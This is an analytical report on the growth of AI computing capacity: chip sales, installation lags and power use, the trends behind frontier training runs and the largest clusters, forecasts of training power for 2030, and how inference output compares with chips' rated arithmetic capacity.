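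Problems with a new product can delay the whole industry at once, as overheating GB200 racks did in early 2025, after cloud companies had received the servers. According to Epoch AI, the share of chips running was therefore unusually low in the first half of that year, and it knows of no comparable problem with the GB300. It also argues that a lasting bottleneck would eventually reduce sales, because companies can't keep buying chips they can't install. Strong sales today are thus some evidence that recent installation went reasonably well, though a company may stockpile chips for a while to secure its supply.

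Using one average lag for every chip also gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI illustrates this with an extreme case in which two thirds of chips wait a full year and the rest start working almost immediately. Suppose cumulative sales have tripled in a year to 20 million H100e. Applying the median lag of one year to every chip gives 6.7 million running, and applying the mean lag of eight months gives 9.6 million. The true number is a third of 20 million plus two thirds of 6.7 million, or 11.1 million. Both estimates are too low because recent sales are so large that quickly installed chips make up much of the number running.

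A constant lag between sale and operation has a modest effect on growth. The total sold tripled in 2025, while running capacity grew 3.3-fold with a constant lag of one quarter and 3.5-fold with two, because the lagged figures include an earlier period of faster growth. A change in the lag matters more. Running capacity grew 4.6-fold if the lag fell from two quarters to one during 2025, but only 2.5-fold if it rose from one to two. CoreWeave's shorter installation times suggest growth nearer the higher figure, but one company's experience isn't enough to establish the worldwide trend.

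Retired chips are a smaller problem. The data don't subtract them, but all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only about 8% of the 20 million H100e. Even if all of those were gone, the total would still be over 18 million.

### Electricity actually drawn

Actual electricity use is lower than the 30 GW of capacity because some chips aren't installed yet and installed ones seldom run at their maximum. If chips are installed one quarter after they are sold, those running at the end of 2025 needed about 27 GW of capacity. If the lag is two quarters, they needed about 22 GW. If data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, AI chips and the equipment around them were using between 13 and 22 GW.

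Epoch AI compares the 30 GW with New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Both figures are maximums, so the comparison is fair, but it is a poor guide to energy use over a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts 10 GW at about twice the average power consumption of New York City. By that measure, the chips running at the end of 2025 used roughly three to four times as much electricity as the city.

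### The same growth in dollars

Growth in sales can also be split by money instead of power:

growth in computing capacity sold = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates give growth of about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.30). Epoch AI more recently estimated that computing performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36–66%). Using that rate instead gives growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in sales since 2024.

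The match is partly luck, because capital spending includes land, buildings and power equipment as well as chips. In the price-performance data, spending on chips alone rose from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63% after inflation. Price-performance also improves in steps. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over. As a result, chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Multiplying 1.63 by 1.91 gives 3.1-fold growth in computing sold, well above the 2.7-fold growth in new installations that Epoch AI estimated in H100e.

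The number format explains the difference. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the bits per operation instead of using H100e. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so most chips get the same score in any format. The GB300 is an exception. Its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so it scores about 1.5 times as high as the GB200, although the two have the same 8-bit rating. With the GB300 counted at 8-bit, price-performance rose by 68% in 2025, and 1.63 × 1.68 gives 2.7. Counting it this way also lowers the trend since 2023 from 49% to about 40% a year.

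The mix of suppliers also affects price-performance. The data use the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but the price Google pays Broadcom for Google's chips, which doesn't include a profit for Google. This is one reason the TPUv6e appears almost six times as cost-effective as an H100. A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise the measured price-performance even if no chip improved.

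Gains in computing power per dollar and per watt come largely from the same improvements in chips, so they can't be multiplied together. Spending growth of 70% and a 49% gain in computing power per dollar already account for the whole 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold. Increasing that figure by another third for better efficiency per watt would give 3.4-fold growth and count the same improvements twice.

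## Frontier training runs and the clusters behind them

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the power needed for one training run has grown only about 2.2-fold a year. More efficient chips explain part of the difference, as they did for OpenAI's fleet, but longer training runs explain more of it. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas computing capacity is a rate, so a developer who trains for twice as long on the same chips doubles training compute without needing more power.

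### Training compute as a total

Four quantities determine the total:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × utilization × training time

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a good example because xAI disclosed more than most developers do. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, reports that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s, may have trained for about 120 days (10.4 million seconds), and performed roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. With the H100's 16-bit rating of about 990 trillion operations a second, those figures fit together at a utilization of 39%:

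100,000 × 990 trillion × 10.4 million × 0.39 = 4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is near the top of the 30–40% that EPRI considers typical of large training runs. The data center had a peak capacity of around 150 MW. If xAI had trained for 240 days instead, the run would have totaled 8 × 10²⁶ operations and used twice as much energy, but the site would still have needed 150 MW.

### Chips, speed and time

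Epoch AI measured how much each quantity contributed to the growth in training compute since 2018. It fitted an exponential trend to each quantity, using models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the models with replacement 500 times and refitted the trends each time.

| Yearly growth factor | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
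|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 |

The first three factors multiply to 3.65, below the direct estimate of 4.17. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. Developers often disclose one quantity but not another, so each trend covers a different set of models. For the models with all three values, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

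Based on the medians, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth in logarithmic terms, training time for 33% and speed per chip for 27%. The share from the number of chips rises to about 48% when the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest.

Utilization seems to have risen slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). But Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models and left utilization out of its main result. If included, it would account for about 7% of the growth.

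The overall rate depends on which models are included. In 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2-fold a year since 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) after excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used exceptional amounts of computing for their time. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since most of their computing went into simulating games, but including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold a year, which is below the 90% interval.

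### From training compute to power

Dividing growth in training compute by growth in training time gives growth in the rate at which the cluster has to compute. Dividing that by growth in hardware efficiency gives growth in power. For efficiency growth, EPRI uses 1.33, the average of two long-run trends for AI chips (1.26 and 1.40).

4.17 ÷ 1.53 = 2.73

2.73 ÷ 1.33 = 2.05

So the power draw of a frontier training run should have roughly doubled each year. Using the ranges for training time and efficiency instead of the central values gives an annual growth factor between 1.7 and 2.4. If utilization also rose by a factor of 1.1, the central estimate falls to 1.9.

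Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. In logarithmic terms, power accounts for about half of that growth, training time for 30% and efficiency for 20%. OpenAI's fleet also grew about fourfold a year, but training time contributed nothing and power accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth. The similarity between the two rates is a coincidence.

Spreading the same training over a longer run reduces the power a developer needs, but not the energy. If power doubles each year and runs become 1.53 times as long each year, the energy used per run about triples annually.

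This calculation has to divide by speed per watt, not speed per chip. The two are easy to confuse here because speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, and the faster of the two efficiency trends is 1.40. Dividing by speed per chip gives growth in the number of chips, which understates growth in power whenever newer chips draw more electricity. A cluster that needs 100 MW with H100s would need 57 MW with GB200s for the same total speed, but dividing by speed per chip would give only 40 MW.

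Direct estimates of power agree fairly well with the calculation. EPRI reports that power grew 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025 for the five largest models at any time, and 2.1-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.3) over about 15 years for the ten largest. These estimates are based on the hardware that developers disclosed rather than on metered power, so they share some inputs with the decomposition.

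The white paper also gives a simple version of the calculation:

4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27

This result matches the historical trend partly because of the inputs used. The 1.26 figure is growth in training time among all notable models since 2010. Among the ten largest models since 2018, training time grew about 1.5-fold a year, and using that figure instead gives 1.9-fold growth in power. EPRI acknowledges that the numbers come from different data sets. The calculation shows why power grows about half as fast as training compute, but it isn't precise enough to determine whether power grew 1.9-fold or 2.3-fold.

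The same division applies to the step from GPT-4 to Grok 3. According to EPRI, training compute rose 20-fold, while power rose from 22 MW to about 150 MW, a factor of 6.8. That leaves a factor of 2.9 to explain. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Grok 3's longer run of 120 days contributes a factor of about 1.26. If OpenAI used A100s, as was widely reported, the H100's better efficiency contributes another factor of 2.0. The remaining factor of about 1.15 could be better utilization or error in the estimates. The two models were released 1.9 years apart, so power grew 2.7-fold a year, faster than the long-run trend.

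### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

In August 2025, EPRI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The forecast makes separate assumptions about each factor and draws random values from their ranges, rather than simply extending the 2.2-fold trend.

| Factor | Recent growth a year | Assumed growth a year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.26–1.40 | 1.33–1.52 |
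| Training time | 1.26–1.50 | 1.10–1.20 |
| Resulting power | 2.2 | 2.2–2.9, median 2.6 |

The range for 2030 is wide because a modest difference in yearly growth compounds over five years. The white paper describes its starting point as around 100 MW in early 2025, but its fitted trend line stood at about 80 MW, and that figure reproduces the published range:

80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

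At the median rate of 2.6, the result is about 9.5 GW. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would nearly double all of these figures. But Grok 3 was well above the trend, and a forecast that starts from an unusually large run tends to come out too high.

The higher efficiency assumption of 1.52 includes a one-time doubling of operations per watt from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training, spread over five years. The matching assumption for H100e per MW is 1.33, because that measure doesn't count a change of format. Developers who had already switched by 2025 can't gain from the switch again.

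The forecast exceeds the historical trend mainly because of slower growth in training time. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days. At 26% growth a year, they would last 400 days within six years, which is close to the limit of 14 or 15 months after which EPRI says a run no longer makes sense. With a run that long, a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish a better model at the same time. The longest disclosed run for a recent large model was 180 days, for Falcon-180B. Competition favors even shorter runs, because a developer can't release the model until training ends.

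When training time grows more slowly, developers can either expand power faster or accept slower growth in training compute. Suppose runs stop getting longer and efficiency improves by 33% a year. A developer would then have to expand power 3.2-fold a year to get 4.2-fold growth in training compute, while continuing to expand power 2.2-fold a year would give only 2.9-fold growth. The white paper's main forecast assumes something close to the first response. EPRI treats that assumption as a major uncertainty, so it presents the 2.2-fold trend in power as a more conservative alternative.

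That alternative seems safer for estimating the power of a single run. Developers choose cluster size, training time and training compute together, with limited money. EPRI itself considers growth near the top of its range less likely to be achievable, and its forecast doesn't model limits on electricity supply.

### What has happened since the forecast

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. This estimate covers only language models and starts two years later than the earlier estimate of 4.2-fold a year, so the difference between them does not show that growth accelerated. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis had already found 5.0-fold annual growth for the largest language models since mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Language models were catching up with the largest models of other kinds until about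 2020 and have been at the frontier since.

If training time still grows 1.53-fold a year and efficiency 1.33-fold, fivefold annual growth in training compute requires power to grow 2.5-fold a year. But the training times of recent models are mostly unknown. If runs have stopped getting longer, power would have to grow 3.8-fold a year for the same growth in compute.

There is little direct evidence of how much power the newest training runs draw. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* tracks the highest power estimate in Epoch AI's model database by month. In August 2026 the record was still "over one hundred megawatts", about 20 times the figure for GPT-3 in 2020. If power had grown 2.2-fold a year from Grok 3's 150 MW, the record would have been around 490 MW by then.

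The apparent standstill probably reflects missing disclosures. EPRI noted in 2025 that many models lacked enough public information for a power estimate, and the largest data centers have since grown far beyond 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists three sites with over 800 MW of IT power in November. The third is OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. The white paper listed a plan for 1.2 GW at Abilene in 2026. If that plan referred to facility power, the site is close to schedule, since 824 MW of IT power is about 1.15 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4.

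These sites have enough power for runs as large as the forecast expects. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the largest by IT power, has about 1.24 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, already within the 1 to 2 GW forecast for the largest run in 2028. This doesn't establish that anyone has trained a model with a gigawatt, because, as Epoch AI points out, a data center can run many workloads at once or serve several users.

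A training run can also use more than one site. Google trained its Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas. Training models to reason also relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. EPRI notes that this work may use different infrastructure from earlier stages of training. When a run is spread out in these ways, its power is harder to define and can be higher or lower than the capacity of the largest site.

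### The largest clusters from 2019 to 2025

Clusters offer a more direct view of power because their growth doesn't depend on training time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, each on a single campus and with at least 1% of the computing capacity of the largest system of its time. Its growth rates are based on the 57 systems that began operating between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked in the top ten when they started.

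| Yearly growth factor | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, 16-bit | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Facility power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Efficiency, 16-bit | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |

Multiplying growth in power by growth in efficiency gives a factor of 2.7 a year, a little above the measured 2.5. The gap is mostly due to rounding. Pilz and colleagues also describe power as doubling every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 a year. Multiplying that by the 1.34 growth in efficiency gives 2.5.

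These results can also be used to check the difference between growth in speed per chip and growth in speed per watt. If speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and speed per watt by 1.34, site power per chip grew by a factor of 1.19 a year. The number of chips also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and multiplying the two gives 1.9, the measured growth in total power.

These trends are for the ten largest systems, and the single largest system grew more slowly. In January 2019 the largest was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and 13 MW. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and about 300 MW. Colossus had a little over 50 times Summit's computing capacity and 23 times its power, so capacity grew about 1.9-fold a year and power about 1.7-fold. Summit was unusually large for its time, so starting the comparison there lowers the growth rate.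 The regression is less sensitive to a single exceptional machine.

Pilz and colleagues reconciled 2.5-fold growth in clusters with fourfold growth in training compute by calculating the computing capacity that each of the largest runs needed. They divided each run's training compute by its training time and by an assumed utilization of 40%. The capacity needed grew 3.4-fold a year.

They compared this with growth in company-owned systems, since companies carry out nearly all large training runs. The 16-bit computing capacity of those systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for systems owned by governments and universities. Rating each system in the fastest number format it supports raises the company figure to 3.0-fold, because newer chips added 8-bit arithmetic. This isn't significantly different from the 3.4-fold growth in training runs with training time removed (p = 0.18),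 so the two rates are consistent.

Developers could also expand runs faster than clusters, because the largest company systems over the period had about ten times the computing capacity that the largest runs required. The gap was smaller for Grok 3. At 40% utilization, its run needed a capacity of about 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, while all 200,000 chips at Colossus could perform 4 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit, about four times as many. A factor of two comes from comparing 16-bit training with an 8-bit rating, and the rest comes from the second 100,000 chips, which xAI added after training began.

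### Faster growth at single sites since 2024

More recent data suggest that the largest sites are growing somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a September 2026 finding that the record in IT power has been doubling every ten months. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 1.9- to 2.0-fold in the supercomputer study.

The two rates are measured differently. The older one covers the ten largest systems over six years, including government machines, and uses facility power. The newer one follows only the record-holder over about two years and uses IT power. The estimates of each site's IT power are also uncertain, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In a simple comparison of two sites two years apart, an error of that size in one estimate would change growth from a factor of 2.3 a year to as little as 1.9 or as much as 2.7.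 The evidence is consistent with a modest acceleration but too weak to establish one.

The record for computing capacity grew faster, 3.3-fold a year from August 2024. Epoch AI based this estimate on only ten record-setting observations. When it varied the capacities and dates at random to reflect their uncertainty, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. If power grew 2.3-fold a year, that range implies an efficiency gain of anywhere from zero to about 120% a year, so these data alone give little support to the central figure of 43%.

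Epoch AI also projects that no site will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several very large projects are due. Growth in the size of the largest site could therefore look slow over the next year and then jump, even if total construction continues steadily.

### When computing capacity is a guess based on power

Some published figures for computing capacity can't be used to measure efficiency because they were calculated from power. The clearest cases are planned clusters in the supercomputer database. For many of them, Epoch AI notes that computing capacity is a "very rough estimate based on stated power capacity and the completion year". The table divides some of these estimates by the stated power.

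| Planned cluster | Planned year | Power (MW) | Estimated H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 3 GW cluster | 2028 | 3,000 | 5.1 million | 1,700 |
| DataVolt Neom, phase 1 | 2028 | 300 | 510,000 | 1,700 |
| Stargate UAE, phase 2 | 2029 | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| Meta, Louisiana | 2030 | 2,260 | 5.1 million | 2,200 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, phase 2 | 2030 | 500 | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
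| Abu Dhabi campus, phase 2 | 2030 | 5,000 | 20 million | 4,000 |

The last column reflects only what the database's compilers assumed about efficiency, because nobody had chosen the chips for these sites. Its rise from 1,700 in 2028 to 4,000 in 2030 is therefore not evidence that efficiency will improve by about 55% a year. The compilers' guesses for 2030 alone differ by a factor of 1.8, and using the Meta site as the endpoint would give an improvement of 15% a year instead. The Meta site's power figure is also rough, since 2,260 MW is the combined output of three planned gas turbines and not the capacity of the computing equipment.

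For other planned sites, the compilers guessed the number of chips from the power capacity. Reliance Industries planned a 1,000 MW data center in India, so the database lists 450,000 GB200s for it. The compilers then used that chip count to calculate a power requirement of 1,081 MW. Because this figure is derived from the planned 1,000 MW, the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

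Pilz and colleagues excluded planned systems from their regressions, so these guesses don't affect the 2.5-fold trend, but the problem does affect the more recent data on operating sites. Epoch AI calculates most of its computing capacities from a site's peak power and the efficiency of the chips its owner probably uses. Colossus 1 and 2 are exceptions because they have chip counts. For most other record-holders, dividing computing capacity by power just gives back the efficiency Epoch AI assumed. The 43% annual gain therefore mainly reflects which chips Epoch AI expects each company to have installed. The estimates can still be useful for comparing the size of sites, if the assumed chips are right.

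In the older supercomputer data, the calculation mostly runs in the other direction. Only 15% of the systems had a power figure from their owner. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues calculated power from the chips. For Colossus, this gives:

200,000 chips × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 MW

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the server and networking, and 1.10 is the PUE they assumed for 2025. They used 2.03 for every chip. That is close to the ratio for an A100 server, but the ratio for an H100 server is 1.82. Using 1.82 gives 280 MW, which matches Epoch AI's figure for Colossus elsewhere. Overstating the overhead of newer servers makes them look less efficient than they are, which slightly lowers the measured efficiency trend.

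Calculated and reported power had a correlation of 0.97 for systems with both figures. This supports the general method, but the systems range from well under a megawatt to hundreds of megawatts, so the correlation would stay high even if many individual estimates were off by 30%. The 1.34-fold efficiency trend mainly reflects chip data sheets and when operators adopted new chips. It is better evidence than a figure derived from power, because the chip counts usually came from the owners, but it doesn't independently measure how much electricity the clusters needed.

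## Inference output against rated capacity

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor. H100e measures only arithmetic, which suits training fairly well. Inference also depends on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data, so H100e can overstate or understate how much newer chips add to inference capacity.

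### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, a stage known as prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which is known as decode. Both stages need arithmetic and memory reads, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) approximates the length of each by whichever takes longer:

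time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)

Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the learned numbers that define a model), running on a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack can read 576 TB a second, so it needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read all the weights once.

In prefill, one pass through the weights serves every token of every prompt. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 1 ms of arithmetic. With 100 users, the rack therefore needs about 100 ms for arithmetic and only about 1 ms for memory access.

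In decode, the rack reads the weights again for each new token. It also reads each user's cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. For a 1,000-token answer, reading the weights takes 868 ms, however many users share them, and reading the caches adds 0.5 ms per user. With 100 users, memory reads take about 920 ms and arithmetic takes at most 50 ms, so the arithmetic units are busy about 5% of the time.

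Operators use idle arithmetic capacity by serving more users at once and by processing new prompts while other answers are in progress. Epoch AI calculates that arithmetic capacity then becomes the limit at about 870 users per rack with 8,000-token prompts, or 130 with 25,000-token prompts. Beyond that point, adding users slows everyone's responses without raising total output.

Real systems fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth when memory was. The 65% excludes time chips spend waiting for memory, so it isn't comparable with the 30–40% utilization typical of training. These corrections, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token, lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack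 from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

Output per megawatt also depends on prompt length. Epoch AI applied its model to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, which need about 7.3 GW of IT power. The table shows the result for 1,000-token answers.

| Prompt length | Output tokens a second, all chips | Output tokens a second per MW |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 2.7 million |
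| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 0.8 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 70,000 |

Output differs by a factor of 40 across the rows, although the chips and the model are the same. The drop in output is probably smaller for real agents. Epoch AI treats each request as new, but an agent mostly resends text that the system has already processed, and operators cache the results of that processing.

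### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth has sometimes improved much less than arithmetic speed. The next table uses A100 and H100 ratings from *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and Epoch AI's rack figures for the newer chips. The last column shows how many operations a chip must perform on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Bandwidth per MW of IT power (TB a second) | 8-bit operations per byte |
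|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.9 | 2,090 | 320 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 2,300 | 590 |
| GB200 | 8.0 | 3,830 | 625 |
| GB300 | 8.0 | 3,610 | 625 |

From the A100 to the H100, H100e per MW doubled but bandwidth per MW rose only 10%. For work limited purely by memory bandwidth, H100e therefore overstates that generation's gain by a factor of about 1.8. The two gains were closer from the H100 to the GB200, with bandwidth per MW up 66% and H100e per MW up 76%.

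The long-run figures changed in a similar way. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study found that memory bandwidth per chip doubled every 4.1 years and computing performance every 2.3 years, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. By contrast, its May 2026 article reports that the world's total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and total computing capacity 3.4-fold. Totals also reflect the number and mix of chips sold, so they don't show that individual chips will keep improving in this way.

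Bandwidth totals usually count only high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, so they miss chips from Groq and Cerebras that have fast memory built into the chip itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites a Groq chip that has no high-bandwidth memory but can move 150 TB a second. This built-in memory is small, however. The Groq chip that Golden and colleagues tested holds 0.23 GB, so storing Kimi K2.6 would take more than 2,000 of them.

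### Links between chips

Large models have to run on many chips, so the links between chips matter. In an eight-GPU server, each GPU holds an eighth of Kimi K2.6's weights and reads about 63 GB for every decoding step. In a 72-GPU rack, each GPU reads only 7 GB, which leaves more memory and bandwidth for users' caches. But the GPUs must exchange results at every layer, and slow links would cancel the benefit.

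SemiAnalysis measured the difference for the B200, the GB200's GPU in an ordinary server. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), GPUs running the open model DeepSeek R1 each produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. At the GB200's IT power of 2,090 W per GPU, the rack produces about 2.0 million tokens a second per MW. The GPUs in both systems would have the same H100e rating.

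Links can also change a ranking. Golden and colleagues modeled Llama 3.1 70B on eight kinds of chip. Groq's was among the best at decode when they assumed communication took no time, but not when they included communication time.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index estimates each chip's output on agent workloads in GB300-equivalents. The scores come from a model of the hardware, not from running each chip.

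Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 and about 1.9 times that of a B300, which is the same GPU in an eight-GPU server. With the GB300 set to 1, the H100 scores about 0.04 and the B300 about 0.53. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit operations.

A GB300 needs 1.52 times the IT power of an H100, so a 25-fold gain in inference output per chip is about 16-fold per megawatt. Measured in H100e, the gain per megawatt is 1.66-fold.

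Memory size helps explain how the gain can be so large. By Epoch AI's May figures for Kimi K2.6, a user with 128,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 4.5 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves room for 31 such users after the model's weights are loaded, or about 4 per GPU. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB and room for about 4,500 users, or 63 per GPU. That is 16 times as many per GPU, regardless of arithmetic speed. Joining two H100 servers would make room for about 11 users per GPU but require sending data over slower links.

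### Why inference capacity grew faster

Epoch AI combined the index with its chip sales data to calculate that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this with the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that average inference capacity per H100e rose by 77%.

A change in the mix of chips could produce that rise by itself. As a simplified example, suppose every Blackwell chip performs like a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack and every other chip like an H100. Each H100e of Blackwell then provides about 10 times as much inference as an H100. If Blackwell's share of the world's H100e rose from 30% to 62%, average inference per H100e would rise by about 77%.

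Nexithon also credits serving software, the programs that schedule requests and run the model on the chips. But if each chip has the same index score in both years, better software can't contribute to the measured growth.

The extra growth may not last. In the simplified example, increasing Blackwell's share from 62% to 100% would raise the average by only another 52%. Inference capacity would then grow no faster than H100e until the next generation arrived. Epoch AI's May article projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same as computing capacity. That projection used trends in total arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so it didn't capture the advantage of larger groups of linked chips.

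Growth in inference per megawatt is harder to estimate because Epoch AI gives no power figure for the same year. If fleet efficiency rose by a third, as OpenAI's did on average, power grew about 1.95-fold (2.6 ÷ 1.33) and inference capacity per megawatt grew about 2.4-fold.

### Measured output on Hopper and Blackwell

InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, provides measurements to compare with the index. It runs open models on real hardware with published settings. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists tokens per second per megawatt and joules per token among the benchmark's measures. The simpler tests use prompts and answers of fixed length, such as 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

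SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports much larger gains than the chips' ratings imply. The H100s in its comparison used advanced serving techniques, including separate groups of chips for prefill and decode, so poor tuning of the older chip doesn't explain the gap. The table treats the InferenceX results as gains per GPU and converts them using IT watts per chip.

| GB300 compared with | Basis | Gain per GPU | Gain per MW |
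|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Rated 8-bit operations | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| H100 | Inference Performance Index, agent workloads | 25 | 16 |
| H100 | InferenceX, 8-bit on both | up to 65 | up to 43 |
| H100 | InferenceX, 4-bit against 8-bit | up to 100 | up to 66 |
| H200 | AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Nvidia's claim) | – | up to 20 |

SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 had a gain of up to 55 times over the H100, or about 38 times per megawatt. The ratio between two systems changes with response speed, and each "up to" figure comes from the speed that most favors the newer system. These figures are therefore too high to use as average gains, and the index's lower figure is a safer estimate for a whole fleet.

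Response speed matters just as much for a single system. Nexithon gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user, and the slowest tenth of requests waited more than 9 seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second and 90% of requests had a first token within 0.2 seconds, but total output was only 804 tokens a second. Total output differs by a factor of 61 between the two cases, so a throughput figure is hard to interpret without the response speed.

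In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added an agent workload, AgentX, which replays the pattern of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using synthetic tokens in place of the text. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* reports a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request across the 393 sessions. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the share of input already in the cache at over 95%. At the median, the system therefore processes only about 7,000 new input tokens per request, but it must store and read a cache for all 142,000. Such work depends far more on memory than its prompt length suggests.

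Amazon's Trainium3 came out 4% ahead of Nvidia's GB300 rack in one AgentX comparison. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that both ran GLM-5.2/5.3, an open model, at 4-bit precision, and that Nvidia's system returned its first token sooner. The 4% lead is not measured per megawatt, so it doesn't show whether Trainium3 still has its predecessor's low efficiency.

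The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a similar benchmark, AgentPerf, which counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while meeting speed targets. According to Forkast, the targets range from 20 tokens a second with the first token within 10 seconds to 180 tokens a second with the first token within 3 seconds. The 20-fold gain in the table is Nvidia's claim, as reported by the news digest goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Nvidia helped develop the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation.

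OpenAI makes a similar claim for Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip. Friar (2026) wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that Jalapeño delivered more peak throughput per kilowatt than the commercial systems in OpenAI's comparison, with lower token latency. The test used InferenceX with OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B model. Friar also described strong results on two other companies' models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but gave no figure for the efficiency gain. InferenceX now lists Jalapeño among its chips, which should make the claim easier to check.

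### Power draw under load

Chips draw less than their rated power when they are waiting for memory. Golden and colleagues measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. During prefill, chips drew 75–100% of their rated power on every platform. During decode, the A100 and H100 drew about 50–60%, AMD's MI300 drew 80% and Cerebras's CS-3 drew 100%. Idle A100s and H100s drew 20%.

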